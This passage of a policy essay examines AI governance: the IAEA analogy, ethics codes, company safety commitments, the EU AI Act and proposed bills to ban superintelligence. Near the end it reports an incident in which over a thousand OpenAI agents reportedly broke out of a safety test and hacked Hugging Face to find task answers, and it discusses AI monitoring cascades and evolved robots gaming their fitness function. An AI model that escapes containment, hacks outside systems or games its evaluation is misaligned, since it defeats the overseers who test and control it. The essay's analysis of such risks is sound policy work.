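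It would help to write lasting duties into the treaty and leave numbers, such as compute thresholds, to a technical body. Afina and Lewis suggest the International Telecommunication Union as a model, because governments regularly revise its radio regulations at a world conference. But that conference meets only every three or four years, and the agency would need to be able to change a compute threshold within months, without asking every member to ratify the change. Governments have given international bodies that sort of power before. The IAEA's Board, for example, can add to the list of controlled materials. Governments may be less willing when each change affects some of their most valuable companies.

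### Doubts from the head of the IAEA

Rafael Grossi, who runs the IAEA, told RIA Novosti in July 2026 that he was not a great supporter of what some people call AI governance (*Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом*, 2026). He finds the world of algorithms so complex that it is almost impossible to take in what is happening in Russia, China and the United States. He asked how anyone could put all of it "in one bag" and pretend to be managing it.

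He would prefer a practical approach based on some common criteria. He also wants to work with the leading AI companies to get minimum guarantees, much as the IAEA works with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation. He said he is optimistic about AI overall.

The Russian state agency's headline said that Grossi had come out against global control of AI. *Гросси сомневается в возможности глобального контроля над ИИ* (2026), in the Russian parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета, reported that he doubted such control was possible, which is closer to his words. Grossi knows better than almost anyone what it takes to inspect an unwilling state, so his doubts deserve attention.

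His reason is less convincing than his experience. IAEA inspectors track a few materials rather than trying to follow all the nuclear science in the countries they visit, and an AI agency could similarly track chips. Common criteria and minimum guarantees from leading companies would also describe the early phases of Belfield's agency fairly well. The Rosatom comparison is weaker, because a promise from Rosatom is almost a promise from the Russian government, while a private American company cannot commit the US government.

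Grossi had another reason for caution. He was running for UN Secretary-General (Idiart, *Rafael Grossi*, August 2026), and each of the three countries he named could veto his appointment.

Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, similarly said in October that an AI counterpart to the IAEA was unlikely (Lenta.ru, *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026). He found calls for a comprehensive ban politically understandable but thought verification was technically almost impossible, because advanced work may be secret, AI has a great many users, and the technology is often dual-use, spreads fast and fits into many other systems. He also said the Pentagon's position would matter a great deal, because the American military understands how hard AI is to control.

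Most of these reasons concern AI that people are already using, which inspectors would struggle to police. They apply less to the largest training runs, and even MIRI's treaty, the strictest of the detailed proposals, would leave small runs alone. Kozyulin's point about the Pentagon is stronger. The nuclear powers have always kept their weapons plants away from IAEA inspectors, and their armed forces will probably want the same exemption for AI.

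### Who inspects the leading powers?

Rost rates the IAEA as strong, adequate, strained or failing on each of six requirements from political theory. The ratings are one analyst's judgment, and Rost warns that others could reasonably differ on the borderline cases.

| Requirement | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Strong | Inspectors gather physical evidence, and the Board and the Security Council can act on it |
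| Subsidiarity (decisions stay at the lowest level that works) | Strong | National authorities still run nuclear safety and energy policy |
| Legitimacy | Adequate | States consent to safeguards, but great-power politics affects enforcement |
| Resilience | Adequate | The agency improved its methods after Iraq and survived North Korea's departure |
| Corrigibility (someone can correct what goes wrong) | Strained | States can leave the NPT on 90 days' notice, and permanent members can block action |
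| Non-domination (the people affected can challenge decisions) | Strained | Nuclear-armed powers enforce a ban on nuclear weapons for others |

The last rating reflects an old complaint that the five permanent members of the Security Council have nuclear weapons, forbid them to other countries and decide what happens to those that disobey. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) adds that they can protect their allies as well as themselves, and recommends that AI rules include some way to stop powerful states from doing this.

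An AI agency would begin with a similar divide, because the United States and China have about nine-tenths of the computing performance in the world's AI clusters. Hatz reports criticism that a "club" of advanced states would deepen global inequality. Boudreaux and colleagues warn that rivals will not regard a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. They draw this lesson from the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. China could easily see Belfield's proposed agreement to withhold chips from non-members the same way.

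The NPT offered countries without nuclear weapons civilian technology and a promise of eventual disarmament. Countries that lead in AI could similarly share models or computing time, although this would also spread some of the abilities they worry about. It is harder to imagine what they would promise in place of disarmament, or why anyone would believe them when the nuclear powers still have not disarmed after more than fifty years.

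Unequal inspection would also make an AI agency less effective. The IAEA can leave five nuclear powers largely uninspected and still do most of its job, which is to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. If advanced AI is dangerous, the most dangerous work is probably happening in the leading countries, so an agency that did not inspect the United States and China would miss most of what it was set up to find.

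An international agency for AI would have to inspect the strongest states first, which the IAEA has never had the power to do. The ban on chemical weapons is a better precedent because its rules are the same for every member. New START is also a better precedent because two rivals, the United States and Russia, inspected each other under it.

### When everyone accepts the inspectors' findings

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* while Iran was being bombed. He supports such an agency and expects computing supply chains to be much easier to monitor than nuclear ones. The world has nine nuclear powers but only one TSMC and one ASML. He argues that inspection would still not be enough to prevent a crisis.

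In his view, an AI agency would need access to the largest data centres and a reputation for caring only about the facts. The IAEA had both to a large extent, and hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions about Iran. The war happened anyway, because the dispute was about more than facts and no measurement could have settled it. Iran seemed at least to be considering whether nuclear weapons would make it safer, and Israel was sure they would make Israel less safe.

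Brundage expects governments to share some aims for AI, since hardly anyone wants a model to escape human control or help terrorists make a biological weapon. A minimum set of audited rules could assure each country that its rivals were taking basic precautions, which would ease some of the pressure to race. But rules that everyone accepts may cover only the worst dangers, and inspectors cannot decide what to do about a government that rejects them.

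He also describes a "last mile" problem. The United States and Israel agreed about Iran's enrichment but apparently disagreed about whether its leaders had decided to build a weapon. An AI agency might easily keep track of the ten largest data centres but lose track of some of the next thousand. It might also fail to notice that a company had turned off an important safety feature because it was slowing down the company's automated AI research.

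The other difference is how much time there is to respond. Negotiators designed the 2015 deal so that Iran would need about a year to produce a weapon after deciding to, which left time for diplomacy. Brundage thinks the equivalent for AI could be months, but for some critical changes it might be hours or seconds. Inspectors who visited every month would then discover those changes too late to respond. He wonders whether trusted AI auditors could watch continuously, and says nobody knows yet for which risks this would work.

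Iran's case shows that inspections can work, but that they need a political settlement behind them. Inspectors were confirming Iran's compliance with the 2015 deal when the United States left it, and Brundage finds it plausible that the crisis would not have happened if the deal had survived. Without a settlement, inspectors can also lose access, as they have at the bombed sites.

### Blueprint, set of tools or precedent

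Someone who says AI needs an IAEA may want to copy the institution, borrow its methods, or point out that rival governments have managed something like this before.

The case for copying the IAEA is weak. An exact copy would concentrate on countries that have little advanced AI and report violations to the Security Council, where the United States and China have vetoes. It would also need a physical substance to measure, as the IAEA measures uranium and plutonium. Many of the researchers Hatz reviewed reject copying any single institution, and some expect a "regime complex", meaning several bodies with overlapping duties.

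Afina and Lewis would also draw on other institutions, including a scientific panel like the IPCC and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and medical devices. Rost gives the FDA top marks for accountability and for its power to correct mistakes. But the FDA is a national regulator, and a similar US agency for AI, however rigorous, would not give Chinese officials a way to check an American model for themselves.

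Borrowing the methods is far more promising, because people can judge each one separately. Random sampling works on chips for the same mathematical reason it works on fuel rods. The IAEA requires a state to submit a plant's design as soon as it decides to build the plant. The same rule would suit large data centres, which are hard to hide and take a long time to finish. Baker's hopeful study of nuclear arms control, one of the 43 works, also treats nuclear history as a source of methods.

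Nuclear history offers some encouragement to both supporters and skeptics of an AI agency on the question of political will. Hatz describes work by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe on the years from 1944 to 1951, when leaders seriously discussed handing the most dangerous technology in the world to an international body, an idea that would normally have sounded naive. The chance then disappeared amid Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, secrecy and domestic politics. Zaidi and Dafoe also caution that this is a single case. Supporters who find it encouraging should consider how long the process took. The IAEA opened eleven years after Baruch presented his plan, and the treaty that gave its inspectors most of their work took another thirteen.

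## What have high-level AI ethics codes changed?

Governments can agree on an ethics code much faster than they created the IAEA. In May 2018 a committee of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly rich countries, decided to have experts draft principles for AI. According to the history printed with the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the experts met four times, and ministers adopted the result a year after the committee's decision. Agreement was probably easier because no member had to admit an inspector or give anything up. Researchers have used experiments and audits to study whether such codes change what developers do.

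### What the codes contain

One of the earliest and best-known codes came from a January 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, held by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Its *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists 23 principles: five on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues. At least 90% of the participants supported each one, according to The Servitor's blog post *Remember the Asilomar Principles?* About 1,200 AI and robotics researchers have signed the list.

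Some of the principles are modest, such as Principle 7, which holds that if an AI system causes harm, people should be able to find out why. Others concern the far future, such as the principle that superintelligence should serve all humanity and not one state or organization. Principle 22 covers recursive self-improvement, which "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". It identifies a line of work that someone could oversee, but does not define "strict" or specify who would apply the measures.

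The OECD has five principles for AI: inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values; transparency; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. It also makes five recommendations to governments, on matters such as research funding and help for workers whom AI displaces. The text is not legally binding, but the OECD expects governments that sign up to do their best to carry it out. According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions had endorsed it by 2024, including the European Union.

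UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a longer text in November 2021. Its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) covers eleven policy areas, from gender to the environment, and asks states to apply it "on a voluntary basis". When journalists asked what would become of a non-binding text, officials replied that member states knew the world "needs" it, according to Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021). The Recommendation also rejects the use of AI for mass surveillance, which is unusually specific for an ethics code. But it has no enforcer, and some of the governments that adopted it practise mass surveillance anyway.

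### How opposite actions can satisfy one principle

Asilomar's principle 14 is that AI "should benefit and empower as many people as possible". The French company Mistral can claim to follow it because it publishes its models' weights, which lets anyone run and adapt them. Mistral defended this policy in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) by warning against a handful of companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else.

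A company that keeps its weights secret can cite the same principle. It can offer its model to millions of people while blocking the few who want help making a weapon, and a single engineered pandemic could outweigh large benefits. Choosing between the two policies requires deciding which abilities are too dangerous to release, and the principle gives no guidance on that.

Principle 18, that states should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, has the same weakness. One government could stop developing such weapons and campaign for a ban, while another could build so many that rivals gave up competing, and then say it had prevented a race. Under Principle 5, AI developers more broadly should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety. A company might respond by slowing down, or it might speed up because it considers itself careful and wants a careful developer to set the standards.

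The Asilomar principles are vague, and no court interprets them, so each signatory can keep its own reading. Important laws are vague too. Constitutions forbid "cruel" punishments without listing them, for example, but a court eventually decides what "cruel" means, and the government has to obey.

The institute has since made narrower demands. In March 2023 it called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The laboratories did not pause, and the demand was specific enough that their refusal was clear without a theory of ethics.

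### What medicine has and AI lacked in 2019

The best-known case against relying on principles is *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), by Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute. At least 84 public and private initiatives had published AI principles by then, and many had settled on a list close to the four principles of medical ethics: respect for patients' autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Mittelstadt argued that these principles work in medicine because of four things that AI development lacked.

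Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, and doctors have a fiduciary duty, meaning a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient. Their companies owe that kind of duty to shareholders, and the people a model is used to assess, such as insurance applicants, may want something quite different from the insurer that bought it.

Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association published its first code in 1847 and has revised it repeatedly. Nazi experiments on prisoners led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947. The Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated, led to new rules on research in the 1970s. AI developers come from many disciplines with different habits and may never learn whom their work has harmed.

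Medicine's third advantage is its proven methods for turning principles into practice. Hospitals have ethics committees, and doctors can consult earlier cases. An engineer told to make a lending model "fair" has much less to go on. The engineer could approve the same share of applicants from two groups, or approve everyone below the same risk of default, but no model can do both if the groups differ in average risk.

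Finally, medicine holds doctors accountable. A negligent doctor can be sued and can lose the right to practise. A professional society can expel a software engineer for breaking its code of ethics, but the engineer can keep working.

Hospitals and drug companies also want money, but Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation keeps them from sacrificing patients to profit. If so, the fourth difference looks more important than the first, because regulation restrains a hospital whether or not its managers share the patients' aims. The Tuskegee study also suggests that professed ideals are not enough, since it went on for forty years even though doctors had professed high ideals for centuries before it began.

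### Whether reading a code changes decisions

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, has had a code of ethics since 1972. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested it on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told a random half that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM code, showed them a short version and gave them a link to the full text.

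Everyone then considered 11 situations, most adapted from questions developers had posted online. For each, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. Seeing the ACM code made no statistically significant difference in any situation, for students or professionals. In one situation, the choice was between taking a company's source code home on a personal drive to finish some work and staying late at the office. Of the 29 students who had seen the ACM code, 27 chose to stay late, as did 32 of the 34 who had not.

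This is good evidence that reading a code once has no large effect, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. If the code had raised the share of professionals choosing a particular answer from 50% to 65%, the experiment, with groups of 49 and 56 people, would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting the change, and a smaller chance after the researchers' correction for running 11 tests. The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, which may have reduced the difference between the groups.

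The students' knowledge of the news mattered more. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company programmed diesel cars to limit their pollution only during inspections. Nineteen students mentioned the scandal, and none of them would have written the cheating software. The other students were significantly more willing to write it. Knowledge of the scandal was not randomly assigned, so the informed students may simply have been more careful people. Still, a story about a company that paid about $30 billion may stay in people's memory longer than a list of principles.

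Studies of ethics codes in other fields have had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite several experiments in which people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, and others that found no effect. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis that may explain the disagreement. It found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, but that a code helped where an organization built it into its culture and actively enforced it.

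### What companies did after making promises

Employees can sometimes enforce ethical standards. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, describes the protest at Google over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. After Google's involvement became public in March 2018, about 3,000 employees signed a letter protesting against it. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles, which included a promise not to build AI for weapons. Belfield attributes successes like this partly to the bargaining power that skilled AI researchers had because they were scarce. The protest came before the principles, so the employees deserve most of the credit for ending the contract. Google dropped the promise on weapons in February 2025.

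Researchers have tested companies' written commitments to a government more systematically. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a company had hired outsiders to attack its model in search of weaknesses. They gave a company one point for each criterion that its own public documents showed it had met by the end of 2024.

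The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 criteria, and Apple met four. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company could have excellent security and sensibly refuse to describe it. It could also earn a point while working against the aim of the commitment. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. They wonder whether a commitment as vague as "protecting children"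 means anything.

The scores also cannot show that the commitments caused the good behaviour. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect the first group's normal business already fitted the commitments better. Measuring what the signatures changed would have required a record of each company's practices before it signed, and the White House set up no system for monitoring those practices even afterwards.

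A later promise was easier to check. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks describing which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Four more companies joined later. The Midas Project (2025), which monitors AI companies, found in February 2025 that most of the original sixteen had missed some part of the promise. By November, eight of the twenty, including the Chinese companies Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, had still not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

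Twelve companies did publish a safety framework, however, and only a few had done so before the summit. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by an organization that evaluates AI models, includes frameworks from Amazon, Microsoft, Cohere and the Korean company NAVER. This is probably the best evidence that a voluntary promise has changed what AI companies do. The companies had promised a specific document by a set date, so anyone could see which of them had failed to deliver it.

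Companies find it easier to publish a framework than to follow it when following it becomes expensive. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause if their models approached specified dangers. The four companies had also gradually reversed earlier bans on military use. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and four of the nine companies failed on governance and accountability.

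The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and Axios points out that several of its reviewers share its worries, so the grades may be harsher than another panel's. Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalizes open models. Neither point affects the finding about the pledges, which anyone can check by comparing a company's old policy with its new one.

### Which of the four gaps have narrowed

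The lack of a common aim has changed least since 2019. Some of the companies that weakened their pledges to pause did so by making them depend on what competitors do, whereas a surgeon's duty to a patient does not depend on the standards at other hospitals. Making a pledge conditional may be reasonable in a race, since a company that stops alone may only give the lead to a less careful one. It also bears out Mittelstadt's prediction that ethical decisions become competitive without a shared aim.

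Professional norms have grown stronger within companies, but not across a profession. Most leading American developers now publish safety frameworks and test results, and a company that doesn't attracts criticism. The norm is much weaker elsewhere. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral had no full framework when the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence in June 2026. Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems, starting with uses such as police facial recognition, but AI engineers still don't need a licence.

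Methods for turning principles into practice have improved more. A developer who wants a "safe" model can now pay experts to attack it, test it for specific dangerous abilities and decide in advance what result would delay its release. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that safety benchmarks had expanded and more organizations had adopted responsible-AI policies, but that this work was not keeping pace with AI deployment. The institute's reviewers also found frameworks with no numerical thresholds, no truly independent audit and no clear statement of who could stop a release.

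*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent auditors have access to companies' confidential information, examine the whole organization and not just one model, and keep checking as its systems change. It acknowledges that such audits would work much better alongside legal protection for whistleblowers, detailed disclosure rules and clear liability for harm. All three are forms of accountability, the fourth item on Mittelstadt's list. European law has brought the largest change in accountability.

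### From guidelines to the AI Act

Mittelstadt accepted that principles would have succeeded if they led to a unified legal framework with clear duties towards users. The EU has come closest to this. In 2018 the European Commission appointed an expert group, which eventually had 52 members from universities, companies and civil society. The group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. In early 2020, Belfield reported that Margrethe Vestager, a senior European commissioner, had strongly indicated that EU regulation would build on the group's work. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its preamble cites the guidelines and lists their seven main requirements, including human oversight, transparency and accountability.

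The principles therefore contributed to a law and supplied some of its vocabulary. The Act's definition of an AI system follows the OECD's almost word for word. The OECD reports that the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations also use its definition in laws or guidance. A shared definition is useful because governments cannot compare their rules on AI, let alone check each other's compliance, if they mean different things by the term.

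But the guidelines were not enforceable as they stood. European lawmakers had to add almost everything that an inspector or a court would need.

| | Ethics guidelines (2019) | AI Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Everyone who develops, deploys or uses AI | Mainly "providers", who put a system on the market, and "deployers", who use it in their work |
| What is covered | AI in general | Banned uses, listed high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, some systems that deal with the public, and general-purpose models |
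| Who checks | The organization itself, with a list of questions | National authorities, and the Commission for general-purpose models |
| What follows a breach | Nothing | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for banned uses, and lower maximums for other breaches |

Human oversight shows how much detail lawmakers had to add to each principle. The guidelines asked for enough oversight to protect people's autonomy. Under the Act, the person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to ignore its output or stop it. If a system identifies someone from a distance by their face, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Lawmakers had to choose the number two because it doesn't follow from the principle of autonomy, and an inspector can check compliance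 by asking for the two names.

Much of the EU AI Act's enforcement system came from older European product safety laws, which already required manufacturers of goods such as toys and lifts to document that their products met common standards. AI providers can often assess their own compliance, as many manufacturers do, so the Act relies less on outside inspection than readers might expect from its fines.

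The guidelines had even less influence on the rules most relevant to frontier models. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate section on general-purpose models. Lawmakers added one during the negotiations, along with the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk, which the guidelines' principles did not imply.

By Mittelstadt's test, the Act is a partial success. It is a single framework with real penalties, but it mostly treats AI as a product that must be safe and does not require developers to put users' interests first, as doctors must do for patients. The Act also came into force more than five years after the guidelines, with some of its duties taking effect later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the main rules on high-risk systems by up to 16 months, partly because the technical standards for companies were not ready.

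American principles have not led to a comparable federal law. The companies that made commitments to the White House in 2023 promised to keep them until regulations on the same issues took effect. President Biden then issued an executive order with some binding requirements, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The voluntary commitments remained in place. Mittelstadt warned in 2019 that companies' public promises could give policymakers a reason not to pursue new regulation.

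## How would oversight of a particular line of AI work operate?

European lawmakers started with broad principles and spent years adding the detail an inspector needs. Oversight of a line of work would start with the detail, namely a technique or ability that worries the people who understand it best. The argument for working this way has three premises:

1. Some dangers come from particular techniques or capabilities.
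2. Specialists can say in advance what would count as a dangerous step.
3. Governments can then attach a duty to that step, such as giving notice, waiting for a review or stopping.

*Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI built to keep inventing new things has risks that other AI lacks. The paper also calls for governments to require audits of such systems once they are "sufficiently capable", but it doesn't say how capable that is. A regulator would need specialists to decide, and biologists have at least tried to define which work needs review in their own field. In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council, led by the geneticist Gerald Fink, named seven kinds of experiment that informed scientists should review before anyone carries them out.

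The argument depends mostly on the specialists being able to recognize a dangerous step beforehand. If they can't, a regulator can punish a company after a disaster but can't tell it which act needs permission.

### Regulating a use: acne prescriptions in Utah

"Sector-specific" oversight can mean rules for a field of use, such as medicine, or for a technical line of work. Regulators have far more experience with fields of use, and a pilot in Utah is one of the neatest examples of such rules.

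Since 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions in Utah without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). It can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the AI's decisions after it makes them. After the 500th patient, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

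These stages are more likely to catch common errors than rare ones. Suppose the AI makes a harmful choice for one patient in 100, and the physician recognizes every such choice. The chance of catching at least one is about 63% in the first 100 patients and above 99% in the first 500. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 would probably go undetected, because the chance of seeing it among 500 patients is only 39%.

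Utah can accept that because the likely mistakes are small. If a badly chosen cream irritates a patient's skin, the patient notices and a doctor prescribes something else. Officials can therefore learn from the first few hundred patients, which would be too risky with a technique whose first serious failure might cause a pandemic.

The pilot also provides little evidence about the AI beyond its prescriptions. If a company switched to a new underlying model after the 500th patient, the earlier results would be a poor guide to the new model's mistakes. A reviewer also couldn't learn from any number of acne prescriptions whether the same model could help somebody make a toxin.

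### Reviewing experiments in biology

Biologists have set requirements for particular kinds of experiment for fifty years. In the early 1970s they learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and some paused the experiments that worried them most. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar, where AI researchers would draw up their 23 principles in 2017. The biologists sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each class to a level of containment. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the scheme into guidelines the next year, and research institutions set up committees to apply them.

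Fink's committee was more worried about misuse than accidents. Its seven kinds of experiment included making a vaccine ineffective, helping a germ spread more easily and helping it escape detection. Under US policy from 2012, a project came up for special review only if it involved one of 15 listed dangerous germs and toxins and was likely to produce one of seven similar effects.

The scientist makes the first assessment, a committee at the scientist's institution checks it, and the funding agency can demand changes or withhold the money. A 2024 policy lengthened the list and required federal departments to review experiments that might make a germ more likely to cause a pandemic. In May 2025 President Trump told officials to replace that policy and, in the meantime, to suspend funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which gives a germ new or stronger abilities.

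Clear categories have not prevented disputes. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Nobody doubted that this was an experiment of concern. The US government's expert advisers first asked the journals to leave out the methods. They reversed themselves three months later after seeing revised papers, though the vote on Fouchier's was 12 to 6. The viruses already existed when the advisers reviewed the papers, so the review came too late to stop the experiments.

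Another dispute concerned the boundary itself. NIH paid the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance for research on bat coronaviruses, some of it at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. It decided that the work did not need the strictest review, because nobody had shown that these viruses could infect people. As a precaution, it required EcoHealth to report at once if an altered virus grew ten times as well as the original. In October 2021 NIH told Congress that mice infected with one altered virus had become sicker than those given the original, and that EcoHealth had not reported the result promptly. EcoHealth disputed this. (NIH also said that the viruses in the study were too distantly related to the one behind Covid-19 to have caused the pandemic.)

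Advocates of specific AI oversight want triggers like a tenfold increase in growth, because they are measurable and come with an immediate duty. But this one still depended on the grantee reporting against its own interest.

### Techniques that are meant to surprise people

Evolutionary computation, a tradition in AI research, raises some of the same worries. A program produces many versions of a solution, keeps those that score best on a "fitness function", varies them and repeats the process. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) examines how accidents could happen in this field, using the example of a robot evolved to clean an office. If the fitness function rewards the robot for each mess it cleans, the robot may learn to make messes. If the function doesn't penalize damage to furnishings, the robot may break a vase on its way to a mess.

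Lehman took five standard problems from general AI safety and described how each one arises in evolutionary computation. He did not claim that these dangers were unique to the technique. This supports a weaker version of the first premise, that a technique changes the form of a danger but does not create it. The field had seen few accidents, mainly because most experiments ran in simple simulations where they could do no damage. An overseer could reasonably require a review when work moves from simulation to the real world.

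"Open-ended" AI goes further, because it has no fixed goal to score. One example is Voyager, an AI agent that explores the computer game Minecraft, sets itself new tasks and stores the skills it learns. Sheth and colleagues adopt a formal definition that depends on how well an observer can predict the system. Let L(t, s) be the observer's expected error in predicting the output at time s, after watching the system until time t. The system is open-ended if it meets two conditions:

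- Novelty: for any time t and any later time s, there is a still later time u for which L(t, u) > L(t, s).
- Learnability: for any times t < s < u, L(s, u) < L(t, u).

The novelty condition is a problem for a regulator who wants to license a system only once. However long experts study the system before approving it, it will eventually produce something harder for them to predict than what came before. Sheth and colleagues give the example of a system that makes scientific discoveries, one of which might be the recipe for a dangerous virus. Nobody could list the unsafe discoveries in advance. The claim that specialists can name the dangerous steps beforehand is therefore weakest for this kind of AI.

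Learnability is more encouraging, because an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting what comes next. This gives reviewers a reason to stay with the system while it runs. Sheth and colleagues suggest that a cheap automatic monitor check every output and pass suspicious ones to more expensive models and finally to people. They also suggest a "complexity budget" to keep outputs simple enough for people to understand. These measures involve a trade-off because, by their account, a developer cannot have speed, novelty and safety all at once.

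Open-ended AI would be hard to inspect for two reasons. First, the definition of open-endedness depends on the observer. A virologist and a tax lawyer will be surprised by different things, and a court would need to know whose surprise counts. Second, training runs are hard to reproduce because the system's surroundings change along with it, so inspectors who checked a developer's records by repeating random stretches of training might get different results even if the developer was honest.

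Sheth and colleagues also note that critics could argue that safety rules would stifle a young field, that the systems are too weak to do much harm yet, or that the systems are uncontrollable anyway, which would make the rules pointless. The objection about weak systems supports delaying the duties until some trigger is met, though someone would still have to define that trigger.

### Banning AI that improves itself

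American politicians have recently tried to write duties for recursive self-improvement. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Their announcement referred to an attack on the company Hugging Face. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents broke out of a safety test and hacked into Hugging Face, looking for the answers to the task OpenAI had given them. British lawmakers also have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

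Later that month Representative Ro Khanna described his own bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports on it from a summary Khanna gave to CNBC. In California, state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 8 December. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, but they also list many faults in it.

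| | Sanders and Casar | Khanna | SB 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is covered | Superintelligence, and any system with a "precursor" trait | Models that improve themselves, or that change their own core goals, containment or shutdown controls | Research by companies that spend over $1 billion a year on frontier AI research and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Who reviews | A new federal department, with a board of expert advisers | A new federal agency, with independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory | The companies report; independent checks of the reports start in October 2028 |
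| What triggers a duty | A plan to develop advanced AI, a plan to release it, or a precursor trait | Training or deploying a frontier model, or any self-improvement | The share of compute that goes to AI research, and the use of a newly changed model for that research |
| What officials could stop | Development, possession, funding and deployment, with up to 20 years in prison | Self-improvement, until safeguards exist and the agency approves; unlicensed training and deployment | Research above a compute cap, and research with a new model during a waiting period, with fines for breaches |

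The Sanders-Casar ban on superintelligence would be permanent, while the pause on other advanced AI would end once a federal regulator had set safety rules (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. One problem is that a prosecutor could fairly argue that the best models of 2026 already meet this definition.

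The list of precursor traits has the same problem. It covers anything that "could lead to" superintelligence and names six examples. One is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Others, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), include deceiving people and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A system with any one of these traits would be illegal. But Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors' own press release described today's models as able to automate research and hack into computers. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI, which is hard to reconcile with that wording. Reason is a libertarian magazine that tends to be wary of new federal departments, but its objection is based on the bill's text and the sponsors'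 description of current models.

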